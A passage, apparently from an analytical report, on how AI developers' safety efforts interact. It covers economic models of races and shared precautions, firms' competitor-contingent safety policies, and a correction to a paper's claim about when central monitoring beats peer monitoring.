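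The model depends on some strong assumptions. One is that care completely prevents a firm's own accidents. If care only halved the risk, it would never be worth more than 5, and no firm would pay 7 for it. The model also has two equilibria only if the cost of care falls within a certain range. At a cost of 12, a firm would refuse to pay even if all its rivals were careful, although ten careful firms would each be 53 better off than ten careless ones. Kunreuther and Heal note that this case is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which the good outcome isn't an equilibrium.

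### Tipping, in both directions

Because the efforts are complements, commitments by some firms can lead all the others to be careful. If six of the ten firms commit to being careful, each of the other four has at most three careless rivals. Care is then worth at least 7.29 to each of them, so they choose to be careful too. Five commitments would not be enough, since each remaining firm could still have four careless rivals.

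The reverse can also happen. If four of the ten stay careless for whatever reason, care is worth only 6.56 to the other six, so they stop taking care too. Four careless developers are enough to cause this in a group of any size. Four is four-fifths of a group of five but only a third of a group of twelve, so a group becomes more fragile as it grows.

A large group is easier to tip back than it would be if the firms' efforts were independent, because then each firm would need persuading separately. But in this example it is harder to tip back than a small group, because each extra firm adds one to the number that must commit. Recovery takes eight firms out of twelve and sixteen out of twenty.

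A group of firms can be much easier to tip when their costs differ. Suppose one of the ten is a leader that the others can't influence, and that care costs the other nine 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 7, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5. If the leader is careful and nobody else is, care is worth 4.3 to each of the others, so the firm with a cost of 4 becomes careful too. That raises the value to 4.8 for the rest, so the firm with a cost of 4.5 follows, and so on until all ten are careful. If the leader then turns careless, the firm with a cost of 9.5 drops out first because care is now worth only 9 to it, and the others follow one by one until nobody is careful. With wider gaps between the costs, the chain reaction would stop partway.

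Heal and Kunreuther (2006) study the general link between complementary choices and tipping of this kind in *Supermodularity and Tipping*. In related work, they show that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to win over.

The six firms in the first example still need a reason to go first. An agreement that takes effect only once six have signed would help, because no firm would then risk being careful alone. Among ten firms, a penalty of slightly more than 3.1 for carelessness would also make care worthwhile, even for a firm whose nine rivals were all careless. That penalty is less than half the cost of care, and no firm would incur it if it worked. Excluding careless firms from the exchange of jailbreak warnings might be a large enough penalty, if the warnings were worth that much to each firm.

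Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could play this part. The airlines' association could require its members to screen all bags, and members could refuse transfers from airlines that didn't. AI developers have less to withhold from each other because, unlike airlines, they don't routinely depend on each other's customers.

### Why the type of danger matters

Adding firms does harm in the computer-network version because a careless firm endangers every other firm at once. In the airline version, a bomb in a suitcase can destroy only one plane, so with more airlines a dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular one, which offsets the greater number of careless airlines. With the same costs and probabilities as before, screening bags is worth 9 to an airline with one careless rival and about 9.05 to an airline with a great many. If screening cost 7, every airline would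 do it, however many airlines there were.

Some AI accidents might resemble the bomb. If criminals used Birch's model to break into one other developer's computers, the chance that they would pick Alder would fall as the industry grew. But a new law would affect every developer, as a computer virus does.

Fires are an intermediate case. The insurance agent for Heal's apartment building told him that a serious fire usually destroys one floor and damages the two above and the two below. The number of nearby apartments therefore matters to a resident, but extra floors at the top of the tower make little difference. Similarly, if Congress would react only to an accident at an American developer, adding more Chinese or French firms would not make Alder's precautions less worthwhile.

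Precautions can also be substitutes. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination against a disease that people catch only from each other. There is no point in getting the vaccine if everybody else has had it. Malicious code that spreads through shared software could pose a similar problem for developers. Suppose that scanning for such code costs a firm 7, protects it completely and stops it from infecting others. Each firm that doesn't scan has a 0.1 chance of passing on an infection that costs 100. Scanning is then worth nothing to a firm if all its rivals scan, and 10 if one of them doesn't. In equilibrium, exactly one firm doesn't scan, whether there are three firms or thirty. Carelessness doesn't spread, because each firm that doesn't scan gives the others more reason to do so.

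Precautions are also complements when one firm's protection shifts the threat to others, as a visible burglar alarm sends the burglar next door. Suppose a thief will steal one developer's model, choosing at random among those without strong security. The theft would cost the victim 100, and strong security costs 15. With ten unprotected firms, each expects to lose 10, so none buys it. Once four have bought it, each of the other six expects to lose about 17, so they buy it too. All ten then spend 15 each to avoid an expected loss of 10, which leaves them worse off than if none had bought it, though the public may be much safer if the stolen model would have been dangerous.

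Hidden precautions, by contrast, can reduce other people's need to take their own. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of Lojack, a concealed device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it also protects other owners, and buyers get less than a tenth of the total benefit. As more cars have Lojack, thieves have less reason to steal any car, so other owners have less need to buy the device.

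*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI agents that act for financial institutions. When one agent's failure can spread to others, firms spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows as the damage can spread further. This work is also theoretical, and it concerns firms that use AI rather than those that develop it.

### What developers say they would do

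Safety policies offer more direct evidence of how developers see one another. In these voluntary documents, a firm describes the dangers it will test for and the safeguards it will use.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI has since described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

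In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy, which had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one firm paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that Anthropic didn't feel unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

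Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over Anthropic's research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay if necessary while it keeps a significant lead |
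| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the second and third commitments, safety efforts are complements, since better safety at rival firms would lead Anthropic to do more. As more firms join, the commitment to match one competitor's better measure becomes more likely to apply, because any firm might invent something worth copying. But the commitment to match all competitors becomes less likely to apply, because a single lax firm is enough to cancel it.

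One lax firm could also trigger OpenAI's clause. If each rival has a 10 percent chance of lacking strong safeguards, the chance that at least one lacks them is 19 percent with two rivals and 69 percent with eleven. In practice fewer rivals would count, because both policies cover rivals with very capable or high-risk systems, and not every developer has one.

None of the three commitments covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. A firm would also be most tempted to hurry in this kind of race, a problem that researchers study directly with models of AI races.

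These clauses are evidence of what the two firms intend, or at least of what they want others to think they intend, but they don't reliably predict what the firms will do. OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust, and Anthropic has to judge whether its evidence about competitors is strong enough. A firm could also blame its rivals for a change it wanted to make anyway. Anthropic did drop its unconditional promise, but it was responding to a problem it expected. Its policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses and the rest press on, "has not yet arisen".

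The commitments in the appendix may soon be tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the same threshold that its policy links to highly capable models. The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. If it now delays a model, or decides not to, its explanation should show how much weight it gives to competitors.

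### Does good practice spread?

Anthropic's chief executive thinks one firm's responsible practices push others to match them, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

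This is a plausible way for safety efforts to become complements. But Amodei is not a neutral source, because the argument helps justify building powerful AI. Developers may also be interested in a practice without adopting it. He doesn't say how many practices spread or how many didn't, and he accepts that competition can also lower standards.

He also expects other companies to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. That could make their models safer while reducing what they spend on safety research, so Anthropic's research would replace some of theirs even as good practice spread. Someone who looked only at safety budgets might then conclude that Anthropic's work had led its rivals to neglect safety.

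Commercial rewards could discourage developers from matching each other's safety efforts. If Alder is the only careful developer, cautious customers may pay extra for its models, but that advantage disappears once every developer is careful. Alder would therefore gain less from being careful as its rivals improved.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, considers how rivals might react to Anthropic's new policy. It expresses hope that other firms will copy the new requirement to publish detailed risk reports, and concern that they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both reactions would be imitation, so finding that developers copy one another would not by itself be good news.

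### Watching rivals is a different kind of effort

Even if developers' precautions against their own accidents are complements, their efforts to monitor one another may be substitutes. Suppose Birch and Cedar can each test Alder's model, and each test has an independent 60 percent chance of finding a serious fault. Catching the fault is worth 10 to Cedar, and a test costs it 4. If Birch doesn't test, Cedar's test has an expected value of 6, so Cedar runs it. If Birch does test, Cedar's test matters only when Birch misses the fault, so its expected value falls to 2.4 and Cedar leaves the testing to Birch.

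Putting pressure on Alder may be different. If Alder would ignore one critic but give way to two, much as Carpenter's students did, Cedar's complaint will work only if Birch has also complained.

How one monitor's checks affect the value of another's also depends on whether they check the same firm. In the earlier example of ten developers whose accidents could ruin one another, say Birch is careful and can make one careless rival careful by checking it. If the other eight are also careless, this is worth only 4.3 to Birch, because one of them may well ruin it anyway. If the other eight are already careful, it is worth 10. Checks on different firms are therefore complements here, while tests for the same fault in the same firm are substitutes. Each test would be more worthwhile under an agreement that spread testers across all the developers than under one that let them all examine the most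 prominent firm.

*Too Big to Monitor?* assumes that the monitored units' efforts are complements, but this doesn't settle whether rival firms would find monitoring more worthwhile when other firms also monitor.

The two kinds of effort are still connected, because a developer can match its rivals' precautions only if it knows what they are. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. Monitoring could supply that information, but the promise to match all competitors applies only if there is strong evidence about every firm with a highly capable model. If one of those firms gave outsiders no access, the promise might still not bind Anthropic, even if the others had been tested thoroughly.

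## Does adding competitors make each developer less careful?

In most economic models of an AI race, adding competitors makes each developer less careful, but in one it makes them slightly more careful. The models differ in how much an extra rival weakens the reward for speed and in how much of the danger each firm counts as its own. All of them are theoretical, and their numbers are invented or come from scenarios. But they matter for peer monitoring, because the firms checking one another would also be racing one another.

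A firm that delays a launch for safety may lose the market to a faster rival. Suppose that a month's delay by any one of Alder, Birch and Cedar lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that a catastrophe would cost each firm $20 billion. Delaying is then worth $200 million to Alder. If it also lowers Alder's chance of winning a $10 billion market by five points, it costs Alder $500 million, so Alder launches on time. If all three agreed to delay, the risk would fall by three points and nobody's chance of winning would change, so each would be $600 million better off. But each could then gain $300 million by breaking the agreement, whereas in the earlier example of firms that feared a common harsh law, a firm wanted to stay careful as long as its rivals did.

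### The first model, and the risk of knowing too much

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 0.3 probability of disaster. All teams have the same level of "enmity" towards one another, ranging from 0 if they don't mind a rival winning to 1 if they find that as bad as a disaster.

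The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. It shows the chance of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 12 | 83% | 85% | 85% |

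More teams make the race more dangerous in every column of the table. When all teams know each other's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while a team that is a full point ahead can be completely safe. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together, so the leader tends to choose a lower safety level.

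Armstrong and colleagues call the difference between the columns "the curse of too much information". The information in their model is about capability rather than safety, but a firm that tests a rival's unreleased AI model for dangerous behaviour can hardly avoid learning how capable it is. Peer monitoring could therefore have the same effect. In the table, knowing rivals' capabilities does the most harm with two or three teams. With twelve, it makes almost no difference because the teams take such large risks anyway.

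Extra teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and cutting corners gains little. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With nine teams, however, the risk rises to 10 percent.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces the danger of public knowledge about capabilities to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In its model of two competitors, a lead only improves the odds of winning. Competitors cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close, and take more care if they learn that they are far apart. The first effect is stronger only when small leads are nearly decisive. Otherwise,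 it is often safer for both to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

### Why more firms usually means a faster race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

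When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. The number of firms also affects which policies help. When there are few, giving each firm more resources can improve safety, because firms spend some of the extra on it.

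*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster a race might go than a coordinated effort. In Gan's model, each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Delay usually reduces the danger because it gives safety research more time.

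A lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the industry's total hazard by enough. (Hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small.) With N labs, the reduction a racing lab requires is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. A common rule serving all the labs' interests would require only 0.25 points, because the labs would share the whole benefit of the delay and none would lose ground to another.

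The table shows how long the labs would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

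The 18 months and 75 percent for three labs are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chooses κ so that three labs race at that speed, and the other rows follow from these inputs. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

### Why one model gives the opposite answer

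A year before the AGI paper, its coauthor Polborn published a model in which extra competitors make firms more careful. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each firm decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger but more dangerous, and nobody knows exactly where the danger lies. The loosest restraints in the group determine the chance of a catastrophe, which hurts everyone. If no catastrophe happens, the firm with the strongest technology is the most likely to win.

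In equilibrium, all firms are equally careful, because being more careful than the least careful firm would lower a firm's chance of winning without making anyone safer. A firm that becomes less careful than the rest bears the full harm of a catastrophe no matter how many rivals it has, but a small advantage is less likely to win the prize against eleven rivals than against one.

In one of Polborn's examples, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and a firm whose technology is 2 percent stronger than its only rival's wins 64 percent of the time. The lowest risk that firms can sustain is then 42 percent with two firms, 38 percent with five and 34 percent with twelve. The paper's formula gives a much steeper fall, to 19 percent with twelve firms, but it only checks that no firm would gain from a small deviation. At 19 percent, a firm would gain by loosening its restraints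 a lot. Adding firms still lowers the sustainable risk in this example, as the paper concludes, but the effect is modest.

The risk also depends on who joins, because it depends on the firm that most wants to win. A third firm that valued winning three times as much as the first two would raise the risk from 42 percent to about 65 percent. This matters for AI because the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that some developers outside today's agreements are among the least careful. Every firm being completely reckless is also always an equilibrium in this model, however many firms there are.

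Polborn and Gan disagree mainly because they divide the danger differently. In Gan's main version, each of N labs causes one Nth of the industry's hazard. A lab in a larger group adds less danger by speeding up, so it has less reason to hold back. In another of Gan's versions, each lab remains just as dangerous when others join. The hazard reduction that a lab requires before it will slow down then peaks at three labs, and with more than three, each may slow down.

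Adding labs can still make the industry more dangerous, even if each lab becomes more careful. In this second version, Gan tested up to five labs, and total risk rose with each one added. If the formula were extended to twelve labs, each would use about 11 percent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent when there are three. But total risk would be about 95 percent, because any of the twelve could cause a catastrophe.

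### What rivals do when one firm holds back

If one firm credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris's account of the AGI model. This can leave every firm better off. Peer monitoring would be useful here, since rivals are more likely to believe a promise they can check.

Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. This already assumes that the rivals know about the cut, so monitoring would not make the effect larger.

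In a larger group, rivals might speed up when one lab slows down. Gan shows that when one of N labs slows slightly below the others, they slow too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs, the other always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times what each lab keeps, and with twelve, more than 120 times. When a rival falls back, a lab with a one-in-twelve chance of winning has more to gain from speed than before, while a lab that already has a good chance has less left to gain. The formula covers only small changes by labs that start level. In the three-lab example, where the prize is worth exactly three times what each lab keeps, rivals ignore a slight slowdown but respond to a large one.

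Firms may also delay a launch for selfish reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each launch a new AI system now or test it privately and launch later. A launch shows whether the system is safe. Because the firms use similar technology, the rival also learns something about its own system.

Suppose Alder is launching now, and there is a 70 percent chance that its system and Birch's are both safe; otherwise, both are unsafe. If Birch also launches now, it loses an average of $2 billion this year because of the danger and earns $10 billion next year if its system is safe, for an average net gain of $5 billion. If Birch waits, it learns from Alder's launch whether its own system is safe. If it is, Birch earns $8 billion next year, so waiting is worth $5.6 billion on average and Birch waits. If launching second would earn only $6 billion,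 waiting would be worth $4.2 billion on average and Birch would launch now too.

Competition can therefore lead firms to launch earlier or later than would maximize their joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to rush when launching first brings a bigger advantage and when their technologies are more alike. Reliable private tests remove the need to learn from a rival's launch but not the advantage of being first, so even firms with perfect tests may both launch before using them. The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether a larger group would wait longer, as firms did in the volunteer's dilemma.

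### When two firms can restrain themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several other American developers soon expressed support. That January, he had said he would prefer a general slowdown but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

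Fudenberg and Koh (2026) respond to that call in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by asking when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum and change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the maximum speed. Development is safe while both firms' capabilities stay within the level that safety knowledge can handle. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

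Let α (alpha) be the rate at which a firm's profits grow from its own progress at full speed, and β (beta) the rate at which they shrink from its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). In the simplest version of the model, the risk beyond the safe level is a constant rate λ (lambda), and there are three possible outcomes:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing.
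- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a firm that was ahead would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 20 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. The firms can pace themselves only if the rate of disaster is at least 5 percent a year, and they may still race unless it is above 15 percent. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, those thresholds would fall to 2 and 6 percent. Safety research therefore reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint easier.

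Firms find it hardest to hold back when the danger looks small. A 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would be terrible for the public, but in the first example both firms would accept it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms count only their own lost profits, and note that firms that also cared about the harm to others would pace more readily.

If firms do adopt pacing, one that gets ahead pauses until its rival catches up. The firms can also maintain the safe pace by threatening to race forever if either exceeds it. Both arrangements require each firm to know how far the other has progressed, but developers usually have more advanced models in-house than on sale.

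Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which rivals can see a firm's progress only when it releases a model. A firm can then race in secret and gain a permanent lead before its rival finds out. The table uses the first example's numbers and a discount rate of 15 percent a year.

| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safe level | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that still allows pacing |
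|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing is impossible |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 12 months |
| 8% | 38 months |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

Racing also remains an equilibrium however long detection takes, so faster detection makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. Rivals could also do this if they had access to unreleased models. The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models in 2025 would not have helped, because they covered only models already released. In the model, a hidden system also does no harm until its release, but developers have already had incidents in their own test environments.

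Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had studied firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. At that point, a firm prefers to stop if its rival has, so either can stop first knowing that the other will follow. According to a footnote, the argument extends to any number of firms. The last firm still racing would stop on its own, so the second-to-last can stop knowing that the last will follow, and so on. But if firms learn too slowly that others have stopped, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

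Faster detection can also discourage firms from stopping immediately. If each firm thinks its rival might never stop, a firm that can quickly find out when its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that news rather than go first. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can therefore rule out an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and still faster detection can bring it back. The paper examines trust only between two firms. Trust would probably be harder to sustain in a larger group, where each firm has to trust every rival at once, as in the earlier example of matching security.

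### Checking safety without checking speed

What peer monitoring could do about a race depends on what the firms check and what they have agreed to do about it.

| Model | What rivals' checks could change | What they could not change |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | What firms know about one another's capabilities, possibly for the worse | The winner takes the whole prize |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Whether rivals believe a promise to go slowly | Extra firms shift resources towards speed |
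| Gan | Whether firms can verify a common limit on research | Without such a limit, each lab gains by speeding up |
| Polborn | Whether firms know who is least restrained | That firm endangers everyone until somebody restrains it |
| Choi and colleagues | How much firms learn before a launch | Coming first brings an advantage |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | How soon firms notice hidden progress | If the danger to profits is small, both firms race |

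The White House Accord, under which six companies accepted safety controls and audits, sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still make the race safer. If they led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all that remained. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be about 4 percent.

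Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of research produced 25 percent more knowledge and the labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up in response, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. These results partly reflect the model's assumption that labs gain nothing from serving customers in the meantime, so they give up little by moving computing power into research. Gan also doesn't model how well the audits would work.

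The same reasoning applies to developers who test one another's models for dangerous behaviour but leave one another free to choose their speed. In Gan's model, they would slow down if they faced a common limit on research or if every lab published its capability findings immediately. Rivals could help enforce a limit by checking how each lab uses its computing power, though the limit could conflict with antitrust law. With immediate publication, no lab could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added, so they would slow to the pace set by the common limit. In practice, labs would probably publish late or keep some findings private, which would restore part of the incentive to race, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish.

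## Is there a number of firms beyond which a central monitor does better?

A central monitor can do better once there are enough firms, but this depends on how many peers check each firm and how much the central body costs to set up. *Too Big to Monitor?* makes the most direct claim to have found a threshold, but the claim rests on a mathematical mistake. In the paper's model, a larger network actually makes central monitoring less attractive. A simpler argument does produce a threshold, because one trusted body can do once an audit that several peers would repeat, and with enough firms the savings cover the cost of creating that body. The available data come from American nursing homes, food inspections and online organisations, and do not compare peer monitoring with central monitoring.

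### A regulator with two ways to monitor

*Too Big to Monitor?*, by the economist Guy Tchuente, describes a regulator that oversees n identical facilities, such as nursing homes. The regulator chooses how intensely to monitor them, μ (mu), and each facility then chooses how much effort to make. A facility's payoff is

(1 + λē + μφ)·e − e²/2

Here e is the facility's own effort, ē is the average effort of the others, and φ (phi) measures how well monitoring works. λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, is the strength of the complementarity. The higher λ is, the more a facility gains from working hard when the others do.

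A facility stops adding effort when a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at e = 1 + λē + μφ. Since the facilities are identical, they all make the same effort in equilibrium:

e = (1 + μφ)/(1 − λ)

With no monitoring and λ = 0.5, for example, each facility's effort is 2. It would be 1 if they ignored one another.

The regulator wants as much total effort as possible after paying for the monitoring, which costs Kμ²/2. Its best choice of μ is nφ/(K(1 − λ)). Total effort minus the cost of monitoring, which Tchuente calls welfare, is then

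W = n/(1 − λ) + n²φ²/(2K(1 − λ)²)

The first term is the effort the facilities would make without any monitoring. The second is what monitoring adds, after its cost.

The regulator can monitor locally or centrally. Central monitoring has a higher cost K (K_C > K_D) but also a higher λ. In the simplest version, λ is zero under local monitoring. Tchuente concludes that the λ needed to justify central monitoring falls as the network grows, so for a given λ, central monitoring is better once the network exceeds a certain size.

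Even if this were correct, it would have little bearing on AI developers who monitor one another voluntarily, because in the model a regulator decides on the monitoring and pays for it in both cases. The model also assumes the main advantage of central monitoring, without explaining why inspectors from a head office would make one nursing home's effort respond more to another's. Firms that inspected one another might learn more from each other's methods than firms that dealt only with a central inspector, which would make λ higher under peer monitoring.

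### The mistake in the proof

Tchuente's proof compares how fast welfare grows with n under central and local monitoring. Tchuente correctly includes an n² term for central monitoring but describes welfare under local monitoring as "affine in n", meaning that it grows in a straight line. That is wrong, because the same formula applies to both. With λ = 0, welfare under local monitoring is n + n²φ²/(2K_D), as the paper states just before the comparison, so it also has an n² term.

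The table uses φ = 1, K_D = 1 and K_C = 4, with λ = 0.45 under central monitoring and λ = 0 under local monitoring.

| Facilities | Welfare, local monitoring | Welfare, central monitoring | Advantage of central monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 59.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 220.0 | 201.7 | −18.3 |

Central monitoring is better for up to nine facilities and worse for ten or more, the reverse of the paper's claim. The minimum λ at which central monitoring is better rises with the number of facilities, from 0.32 for two to 0.41 for five, 0.45 for ten and 0.48 for twenty. It approaches 0.50 but never reaches it, so central monitoring is better for any number of facilities if λ is 0.50 or more.

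Other numbers would not rescue the claim. Subtracting local from central welfare and dividing by n gives

λ/(1 − λ) + (nφ²/2)·[1/(K_C(1 − λ)²) − 1/K_D]

The first part is always positive. If the part in square brackets is positive or zero, central monitoring does better at every size. If it is negative, it lowers the total further with each facility added, so once central monitoring does worse than local monitoring, it also does worse at every larger size. The same holds if λ is above zero under local monitoring, as long as it is higher under central monitoring.

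This happens because the regulator monitors a large network more intensely than a small one. In a small network, the facilities would make most of the effort without monitoring, and a higher λ raises that effort at no extra cost. In a large network, monitoring produces most of the effort, so its cost matters more. With λ below 0.50 in this example, the system with cheaper monitoring eventually does better as the network grows.

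Two later papers by Tchuente, *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (2026) and *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026), cite *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025) without correcting it. RePEc, an index of economics papers, listed no revised version in June 2026.

Part of the theorem still holds. For a network of any fixed size, a strong enough complementarity makes central monitoring better. Tchuente also extends the model to networks in which some facilities are more closely linked than others. In that version, if λ is zero under local monitoring, adding links among the same facilities also favours central monitoring. The model therefore supports a claim about how closely firms are connected, but not the claim about how many there are.

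### Two changes that would bring the threshold back

The assumption that monitoring at a given intensity costs the same for fifty facilities as for five is questionable, because local monitoring would probably need an inspector for each facility. Suppose that K_D is n/4, while K_C stays at 4 and λ under central monitoring is 0.2. Local welfare then does grow linearly, as 3n, and central monitoring is better from nine facilities on. But if the central body's costs also rose in proportion to the number of facilities, welfare under both systems would be proportional to that number, and whichever system was better for five facilities would be better for fifty.

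The other change is to have each facility respond to the total effort of the others instead of their average effort. Tchuente explains the supposed threshold by saying that each facility's effort affects more of the others in a larger network. But the payoff formula uses the average, so any one facility matters less to another as the network grows. If the formula used the total, each new facility would strengthen the complementarity. With the original costs and a λ of 0.04 for each other facility, central monitoring would then be worse for up to 12 facilities and better from 13. This version works only for fewer than 26 facilities, because effort becomes infinite as the network approaches that size.

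The second change assumes that a newcomer makes everyone else's effort more worthwhile. Among AI developers, the opposite might happen. In the earlier example, where one accident could ruin every firm, each careless newcomer made the others' precautions less worthwhile.

### Paying for the same audit many times

A threshold is easier to justify on the grounds of duplicated work. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984), by the economist Douglas Diamond, makes the classic argument to explain why savers use banks. Suppose a factory borrows from a hundred savers. If each of them checks the factory's books, they do the same work a hundred times, and if each relies on the others, nobody does it. Diamond's solution to both problems is delegated monitoring, in which the savers put their money in a bank that checks the books once for all of them.

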